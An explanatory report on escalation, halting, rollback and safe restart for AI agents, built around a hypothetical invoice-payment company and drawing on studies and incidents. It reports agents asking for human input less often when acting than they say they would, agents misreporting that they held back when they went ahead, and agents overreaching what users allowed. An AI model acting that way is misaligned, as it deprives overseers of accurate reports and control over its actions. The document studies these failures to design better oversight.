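*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns (single stretches of agent work) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

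Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Only 11% were to get approval before an action, the closest match to the invoice agent's call. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

New users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. But experienced users also let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people gradually switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That can work when one person is watching one agent. Nobody can watch 200 branches that way, so the invoice company depends much more on its agents to call someone.

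Agents probably call a person too rarely. *DelegationBench* (2026) compared what models say about a proposed action with what they do when they can act, and every model it tested stopped to ask less often when acting. Calling too often is also a fault because it wastes people's time, so *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on both precision, the share of their questions that concern a real obstacle, and recall, the share of obstacles that their questions resolve. If an agent asks 50 questions, only 10 of them relevant, and resolves 10 of 12 obstacles, its recall is 83% but its precision is 20%.

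Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command.

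Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the reviewer. But neither fact easily explains the drop over a session, which is what fatigue would produce.

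The same figures show that a tired person adds little as a second check. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer missed. A person who gets three calls a day might do much better than one who gets a hundred, but the experiment didn't test that.

Letting people write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could specify which kinds of action needed their approval. Agents still carried out 148 actions that went too far, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

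The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains.

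The most reliable remedy is to send fewer requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. People also seem to consider larger questions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests, although many of the plan rejections may be matters of taste. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors in among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. The invoice company could do this with a few fake account changes a week, as long as the payment system can't make payments based on them.

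### The ladder and its defaults

An escalation ladder sets who is called first, how long that person has to answer, who is called next, and what happens if nobody answers. Agent software rarely provides one. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies of how agents handle errors and found limited support for structured escalation. Erlang's supervisors also pass failures upward, but a ladder that relies on people needs time limits because they may be asleep or busy.

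For the invoice company, the ladder has to fit inside the half hour for which a branch can hold other branches' payments.

| Who gets the call | Time limit | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI responder | 1 minute | Search the change log and archive, refuse a payment, settle routine calls |
| Accounts clerk on call | 10 minutes | Phone the supplier, release or refuse the payment |
| Finance manager | 15 minutes | Halt or release any branch, call the bank |
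| Nobody has answered | – | The default takes effect |

A separate program should track the time limit for each call, since the branch may have halted and the orchestrator may be the source of the problem. The limit should apply to making a decision as well as to answering the call. Otherwise, someone who answers but doesn't decide will keep the call from passing to the next person.

Time limits keep callers from waiting too long, but they send calls to more senior people when the first responders are overloaded. Suppose two clerks handle the four calls an hour that the AI responder can't settle, and each call takes fifteen minutes. About 17% of the calls would wait past a ten-minute limit, so the finance manager would get one roughly every hour and a half because both clerks were busy. With three clerks, that would happen about once in ten hours.

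If nobody answers, the system can continue, keep the branch halted, or widen the halt. This default matters most at night and during a surge, and it should depend mainly on whether anyone can reverse the pending action.

| Pending action | Continue | Keep the branch halted | Widen the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse, such as a draft match between an invoice and an order | Best choice, with a note for later review | Wastes time | Wastes more |
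| Reversible for a limited time, such as a payment the bank can recall until 5 p.m. | Only if someone will certainly check it before then | Usual choice | If other branches show the same sign |
| Irreversible, such as a transfer to the changed account | Never | The minimum | If other branches have similar actions pending and may share the fault |
| Dangerous to leave undone, such as cooling a cold store | Hand over to a simple substitute | Only once the substitute is running | Only if every branch has a substitute |

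Besanson argues that a system should refuse to act whenever nobody can answer in time, because one that goes ahead when its reviewers are overloaded has no real oversight when it most needs it. That is hard to dispute for irreversible actions, and refusing those may block little work, since Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's wider sample of agents to be irreversible.

Waymo's experience shows the limits of refusal as a general rule. According to the report from Markey's office, driverless cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. That is a sensible default for one car, but a car stopped in a traffic lane still affects its surroundings, and when hundreds stopped this way at once, the emergency services had to deal with them.

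An unanswered call doesn't change how likely the fault is, but diagnosis will take longer. At the costs given earlier, eight hours without an answer would lower the threshold for halting another branch from 10% to about 5%. A branch with a 7% risk should therefore keep running if someone is on the way and halt if nobody is.

The payment hold has an even lower threshold, 1%, so given the same costs, it should continue past the half hour if the risk of a database fault is still 2%. The company needs a standing rule for this because the branch's own authority has expired by then. If the monitoring program has checked the change log and found nothing wrong, payments resume everywhere except to the suspect account. If it couldn't complete the check, the hold stays until a person decides.

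The problem that prompts a call can also delay or prevent an answer. The surge that delayed Waymo's remote assistants also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. If the invoice company's alerts pass through the same network or login system as its agents, one failure could disable both. Regular test calls would reveal this before a real call goes unanswered.

### What the message has to contain

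The clerk who gets the call may have just been doing something else. If the clerk is asked only whether to approve payment 8,841, they are likely to say yes reflexively, because nothing about the payment itself looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. In the invoice job, that information is the supplier's payment history and the absence of a change record.

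A useful message needs five parts, shown here for the original job of twenty branches.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent observed | This supplier's bank account has changed since its last payment in October. The database has no record of who changed it. |
| What has already happened | This branch has sent 46 payments today, none to this supplier. The other nineteen have sent 902, all with details from the same database. |
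| What has stopped | This branch, and all payments from the other nineteen until 2:40 p.m. |
| What is still running | The other nineteen are matching invoices with orders and queueing the payments. |
| What the clerk has to decide | Is the new account genuine? Phone the supplier on the number in the signed contract. If nobody decides by 2:40, this payment stays blocked. |

The first part should keep the observation separate from any explanation. If the message says the supplier has probably moved to another bank, the clerk may consider whether that sounds plausible instead of phoning. The second and third parts should come from the payment system's own records, because agents sometimes say they held back when they actually went ahead.

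The clerk also needs more choices than yes or no. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give agents. They recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach, and making it clearer which actions a person can reverse. For the changed account, the clerk might refuse only this payment, or forbid payments to any account without a change record.

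Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. If the clerk confirms three changed accounts in a morning, the system should still ask about the fourth. Each approval should cover one supplier, one account number and one amount, and the payment system should reject the transfer if any of these has changed since the approval.

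## Stopping at a safe point and deciding when to restart

When the company puts payments on hold, its twenty branches are all in the middle of a task. Some are reading invoices, others are updating the accounts, and a few may have just sent a payment order to the bank. A restart has to begin from the state the halt leaves behind, so it matters exactly where each branch stops.

### When the halt takes effect

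Toyota's fixed-position stop halts everyone on the line at what Lean Blog calls a common break point between steps. Miller advises stopping immediately only when people are in danger.

An agent can stop reading at any moment, because reading changes nothing and can be repeated. It can also stop partway through a reversible change, such as an edit to a draft in its workspace, if it has a checkpoint from before the edit. With a commit action such as a payment, the agent should stop either before it sends the payment order or after it has recorded the bank's reply, because stopping in between leaves the outcome unclear.

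When an agent can safely abandon its current unit of work, whether it should finish first depends on how long the unit takes. In the earlier example, an affected branch lost $2,000 an hour, so letting it finish a ten-second unit costs about $6 even if the fault has certainly reached it. If freezing the branch mid-unit leaves a half-finished record that takes $20 of a clerk's time to sort out, finishing is cheaper for any unit shorter than 36 seconds. That limit rises to two minutes if there is only a 30% chance that the fault has reached the branch.

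This calculation doesn't apply to the payment that raised the alarm, which the branch should hold back in any case. It also doesn't apply to an agent that controls machinery near people, which should go straight to a safe state.

Short units also make a full halt faster, because the halt is complete only when the slowest branch reaches its stopping point. If the smallest unit is a whole batch of payments instead of a single payment, the halt could take hours.

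### A payment run that stops halfway

Suppose a branch pays an invoice in four steps, and a halt arrives after the second.

| Step | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark the invoice as "being paid" | Remove the mark | Nothing |
| 2. Send the payment | Ask the bank to return it | A fee, or the whole loss if the recipient has withdrawn the money |
| 3. Record the payment in the accounts | Add a correcting entry | Both entries |
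| 4. Email the supplier | Send a correction | The first email, which the supplier may have acted on |

A database can group changes into a transaction, which it applies either completely or not at all, so a halt partway through leaves none of them in place. The company can't put all four steps in one transaction because its database doesn't control the bank or the supplier's inbox.

The usual substitute is a saga, a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating action that undoes its effects (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026). The second column of the table lists the compensating actions for the payment.

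If the account is genuine, the company should complete steps 3 and 4, since the money has gone to the right place. If the account is false, the company should undo the completed steps, starting with the latest. It has to try to recover the money before it removes the mark, because another branch that found the invoice unmarked and unpaid could pay it again.

A saga protects less than a transaction because each step takes effect as soon as it finishes. Another agent might use the entry from step 3 before the company corrects it, and someone would then have to correct that agent's work too. When a failure affects a whole workflow, *SagaLLM* (2025) follows the dependency graph to find which operations need compensating.

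Some actions can be undone only before a deadline. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every service include in its reply whether the caller can undo the action and, if so, by when. If one service calls several others, the earliest of their deadlines applies to the whole action. A clerk who knows that the bank accepts payment recalls until 5 p.m. can judge how urgent the call to the supplier is.

Perera and colleagues built a system that records each tool call an agent makes. When a call fails, the system retries it, then has a model look for an alternative. If neither works, it undoes everything in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The system left no stray bookings in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent left some every time. With GPT-5.4 in place of a weaker model, the system failed all three runs. That is too few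 runs to tell which model is better, but the failures show that the method is not yet dependable.

The system also has two limitations that would matter for payments. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is dangerous when the tool makes bank transfers. It also can't undo only part of a job, so if a branch failed on its 47th payment, the system would try to recall the first 46.

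Automatic undoing needs a limit, just as retrying does. Perera and colleagues also tested SagaLLM, after repairing its code so that it would run. In one test without limits, it kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up.

### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

The worst point to stop is after the bank makes a payment but before the branch receives confirmation. If the connection drops then, the branch can't determine whether the bank completed the payment or never received the order.

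*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) created this situation in 12 workflows, including wire transfers and subscription renewals. Agents completed 84% of trials when the confirmation arrived, but only 47% of those successful trials succeeded again when it went missing. Simply retrying produced duplicate effects in 53% of trials, including all 400 trials in the five workflows with no protection against repeats.

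The main study used small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but a better model would not have prevented those duplicates because the surrounding software did the retrying.

The standard protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same whenever the sender repeats a request. A bank that has already processed a payment with that key returns the earlier result instead of paying again. In the UndoBench trials, keys prevented every duplicate on the three services that supported them. But the other services ignored the keys, so the overall duplicate rate fell only from 53% to 45%.

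The payment system, not the agent, should derive the key from the invoice number. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes its request afresh on each attempt, so a key computed from the wording may change. Models can also choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 made no such mistakes.

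If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check what happened before it retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this significantly reduced duplicates in every setting it tested. However, a check can rule out a duplicate only once the first request can no longer succeed. In a run described in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a post on LinkedIn, got no reply, and looked at the list of recent posts before publishing again. The original request then went through late, and the post appeared twice.

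Whether an agent acts first or records the action first, an interruption between the two steps can make it recover incorrectly. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 workflows with outside effects and interrupted each one at that point. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, usually because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, usually because it skipped an action that had never happened. Real interruptions rarely come at exactly that moment, so these are not everyday failure rates.

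A safer method is to write two records. Before paying, the branch records that it is about to pay invoice 8,841 with a particular key, and afterwards it records the bank's reply. If the branch restarts and finds only the first record, it repeats the order with the same key. The bank then pays once, whether or not it received the original order. A company probably has to add this itself, since *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once.

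### What a checkpoint can restore

Undoing work is much easier if nothing has left the agent's workspace. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back outside effects until it accepts the work that produced them. In tests without a model, the system took a median of about 4 milliseconds to return the workspace to its earlier state.

Restoring the files alone isn't enough, because the agent's context may still contain the error. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves the files and the context together each time the agent makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, write a note about what went wrong, and continue from there with the note in its context. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62% to 88%.

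The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time.

| What the system restores | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Files and context, with a note about the failed attempt | 88% |
| Files only, with the note | 66% |
| Files and context, without the note | 51% |
| Context only, with the note | 44% |
| Nothing; the agent simply continues | 62% |

Restoring only the agent's context was worse than restoring nothing. The context then described the files as they were before the failed attempt, while the real files still contained the changes from that attempt. A company that restores its invoice agents without restoring the shared accounts could create the same mismatch.

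Restarting a job from the beginning is simpler but discards good work. In one of the tasks, an agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some files without changing them. One agent restarted 26 times, losing the finished repairs each time, and never met all the requirements. The agent with checkpoints went back to just before the cataloguing step and succeeded.

These tasks suited the method because the agent could see from automatic tests when it had failed, and nearly everything that mattered was in the workspace. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing outside effects is rarer still.

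A checkpoint also preserves any fault that existed when the agent saved it. Wang and colleagues judged from the transcripts of 95 failed runs that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the agents to confirm these judgements.

SHIELDA, a 2025 design, is meant to trace an execution error to the planning mistake behind it. Zhou and colleagues list 36 kinds of error across 12 parts of an agent system. For each kind, the design can combine an immediate response, a change in what the agent does next, and a return to an earlier state. The idea fits the 56 runs well, but it has been tested on only one case, with a coding agent, so its success rate is unknown.

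### Conditions for restarting

Before halted work continues, five conditions should hold.

| Condition | What would satisfy it in the invoice job |
|---|---|
| Someone has explained or contained the anomaly | A clerk has confirmed the change with the supplier, or the payment system blocks every account like it |
| Someone has checked the work done before the halt | Payments that used the suspect data match a trusted source |
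| The saved state is still current | Each branch has reread the bank details and asked the bank which payments went out |
| A limited trial has passed | One branch has worked through some known cases without a new anomaly |
| Someone with authority has agreed | The finance manager has seen the results of the other checks |

The order matters because each check relies on the ones before it. Nobody can tell which payments to check without some idea of what went wrong, and a trial on outdated data is a poor guide to how the branches will behave on current data.

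An anomaly is still unexplained if a search for its cause finds nothing. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, severely overdosed several patients in the 1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes one case at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986, the machine stopped during a treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the manual didn't explain. The screen showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She pressed P to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused, and the patient felt a second shock. Later simulations suggested that he had received roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose, and he died five months after the treatment.

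The center treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day, then shut it down for testing. The manufacturer's engineers couldn't reproduce the malfunction, and an outside firm found no electrical fault. The center put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it gave another patient a fatal overdose and displayed the same code.

This time the center's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service immediately and went through the operator's actions with her. They discovered that the fault occurred when she edited the prescription quickly. Hager could then produce the malfunction at will, which supports an explanation much better than failing to find a fault in testing.

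### When a temporary fix is enough

A company can sometimes restart safely before it knows the cause. The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the newer Therac-25, but separate protective circuits kept its beam from turning on, so the error only tripped fuses and breakers. AECL, the manufacturer, later announced a comparable protection for the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner describe it as a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level, whether the fault is in the hardware or the software.

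A temporary fix is enough to restart if it blocks the harm from every cause that is still plausible. Suppose the payment system blocks all accounts that were changed without a record. That covers a careless clerk or a thief who altered a few accounts this way, but not a faulty database that returns wrong details for accounts with no sign of a change. The other branches should keep holding their payments until someone rules out a database fault.

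A temporary fix can also hide the underlying fault. Students using a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago sometimes blew fuses three times a week, and had done so since the machine arrived. A physicist there traced the cause only after hearing about the Therac-25. A temporary fix should therefore have an expiry date, and someone should investigate if it is needed repeatedly.

The opposite mistake is to fix one cause so narrowly that similar faults remain. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight, a large US stockbroker, ran a weekend recovery test in October 2011. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, which cost the company almost $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and made some changes to that system. It did not consider whether its other systems could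 send bad orders or create a way to test whether those systems were using outdated data, and less than a year later a different error nearly ruined the company.

### Finding the work that used bad data

If the supplier database was wrong, correcting it doesn't correct the payments that branches have already made. Someone has to trace where the bad data went:

1. List every lookup of the suspect data since the last time it was known to be right.
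2. Mark every output that used one of those lookups, including payments, notes and emails.
3. Mark everything that used a marked output, and repeat this step until it finds nothing new.

Marked work may be correct, but it needs checking. In the earlier example, the twenty branches had made 948 payments before the hold. Suppose the company trusts its 9 a.m. backup, and 380 of the payments used lookups made before then. A program can compare the other 568 with the backup. If only seven differ, a clerk needs to phone seven suppliers instead of 948.

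Stopping after the second step would miss a lot. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents typically reused the bad information five times before the failure became visible. In 43 of the 95 runs, the information had spread to at least three parts of the system, such as an agent's notes, messages to other agents, and files.

People can also easily correct an agent's next action but leave the false information in its context. In 34 of the runs, the system responded to the problem, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response completely removed the bad information. An invoice agent with a false account number in its context may therefore use it again after someone corrects the database. The agent should restart from a checkpoint made before the lookup, or with a new context.

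As with Airlock, tracing works only if the agents keep records from the start. If they store each payment with the version of the supplier's details it used, the first two steps require only a simple search. Without these records, the company has to check everything its agents did during the suspect period.

### Retries and the circuit breaker

An agent doesn't need to meet the full list of conditions to restart after a dropped connection. The right response depends on whether the fault is transient or permanent and whether it is explicit or hidden, as in the ToolMaze tests.

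| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, such as an error message | Retry a few times, with longer waits between attempts | Stop retrying, and use an equivalent service or wait for a repair |
| Hidden, such as a wrong account number | Read the data again, compare the results, and check work from the suspect period | Compare with an independent source, trace the affected work, and meet all five conditions |

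Software can handle the top row without calling a person, as long as the actions it repeats are safe. In one test by Perera and colleagues, an agent had to schedule jobs on machines that sometimes broke down. Their system completed the schedule in all three runs with temporary breakdowns, and stopped without leaving unwanted effects in all three runs with permanent ones.

Retries become a problem when many branches share the failing service. If each of twenty branches retries a lookup three times, a struggling database gets 80 requests instead of 20. Programmers limit this with a circuit breaker, a small program between the branches and the service. It has three states, with names borrowed from electrical circuits, where current flows only if the circuit is closed:

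- **Closed:** Requests go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** After too many failures in a set period, the breaker refuses every request for a while, perhaps a minute.
- **Half-open:** The breaker lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, it closes again, and if they fail, it reopens.

Erlang's restart limit also stops repeated attempts, but it counts process restarts, while a breaker counts failed requests to a service. If all twenty branches shared one breaker, it would open after five failures in total, rather than five in each branch.

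To catch a hidden fault, the breaker has to count failed checks too, such as a changed account with no record.

A few trial requests are also weak evidence that a rare fault has gone. If a share f of lookups is still wrong, the chance that n trial lookups all pass is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of lookups are wrong, ten trials will all pass about 90% of the time. It takes about 300 trials to reduce that chance to 5%. Choosing which cases to test helps more than adding random ones. The invoice company should test the account that raised the alarm and others with recent changes, and compare the results with signed contracts. During the trial, the branch should prepare payments without sending them.

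### Trying a repair on one branch first

Knight's second failure shows why a repair needs a trial. On 1 August 2012, the company was using new software on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. When installing it, a technician had missed one of the eight servers, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the old program on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders without registering that the original ones had already been filled.

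Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and its staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. Trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers then started running the old program too. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. It settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the findings.

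The staff went back to an earlier version, which probably seemed cautious, without testing whether the new software was at fault. If they had halted trading first, a wrong guess would only have lost them time. Changing one server first might have let them see it start to fail before they changed the other six. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

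Some newer agent systems treat each repair as a trial that can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, which saves a checkpoint before a repair and logs its actions. It scores how severe the problem is, and if the score doesn't justify keeping the repair, an undo agent reverses those actions.

### Restarting one branch at a time or all together

The invoice company can also restart its branches in stages, perhaps one, then five, then all twenty. Suppose the first branch must run for fifteen minutes before the company can tell whether the fault is still there. Keeping the other nineteen idle for that time costs $475 at the earlier rate of $100 an hour each, while running them with the fault would lose $9,500. Restarting in stages is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the repair has failed. If the nineteen can do other work and hold only their payments, waiting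 costs $95 and the threshold falls to 1%.

A fault confined to one branch doesn't need this, because the other branches never stopped. The stopped branch can restart as soon as it meets the conditions.

When one branch returns to a checkpoint, another may have to return with it. Suppose a matching agent goes back to its 9:00 checkpoint, but a payment agent keeps an invoice the matching agent sent it at 9:20. The restored matching agent has no record of sending that invoice and may send it again. Either both agents have to return to a point before 9:20, or the payment agent has to recognize the duplicate. Stock exchanges face a similar problem when they reopen, which is why options trading waits until the underlying stock has a fresh price.

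Restoring too much can undo the work of unrelated agents. *ACRFence* mentions reports of this happening with the undo function in Cursor, a coding tool. Giving each branch its own copy of the files would prevent this, provided that the branches don't need each other's changes.

Even after a successful restart, work takes time to return to normal. Lean Blog compares an assembly line to cars at a traffic light, which start one after another when it turns green. Toyota sounds an alarm so everyone knows the line is about to move. The invoice branches may have half an hour of payments queued. If they release all the payments at once, nobody will have time to stop a bad one. At 25% above the normal pace, the queues would clear in two hours, and people could still check the first payments before the rest went out.

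### Who agrees to the restart

Software can restart work by itself after an explicit, transient fault, because someone approved that rule in advance. After a hidden or unexplained fault, the decision to restart should go to a person who can see the evidence and has the authority to keep the work stopped. In the invoice job, that person is the finance manager. The branch that raised the alarm shouldn't decide, since it may still have the false information that caused the problem.

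The Therac-25 operator had the authority to restart the machine but very little evidence for judging whether it was safe to do so. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged, the audio monitor was broken, and the dose on the screen was wrong. She had also learned to expect harmless stops. *The Operator Interface*, a companion piece to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that a therapist at another clinic saw about 40 dose malfunctions on some days.

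The machine did limit retries, since the operator had to reset it completely after five uses of the P key. That limit might have been sensible for a minor electrical fault, but a single overdose could kill. A retry limit should depend on the worst that one more attempt could do. A payment to an unexplained account, for example, should not be retried until someone has checked it.

In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked the manufacturer to remove the option of continuing with a single keypress. The first accident in Tyler happened four months later.
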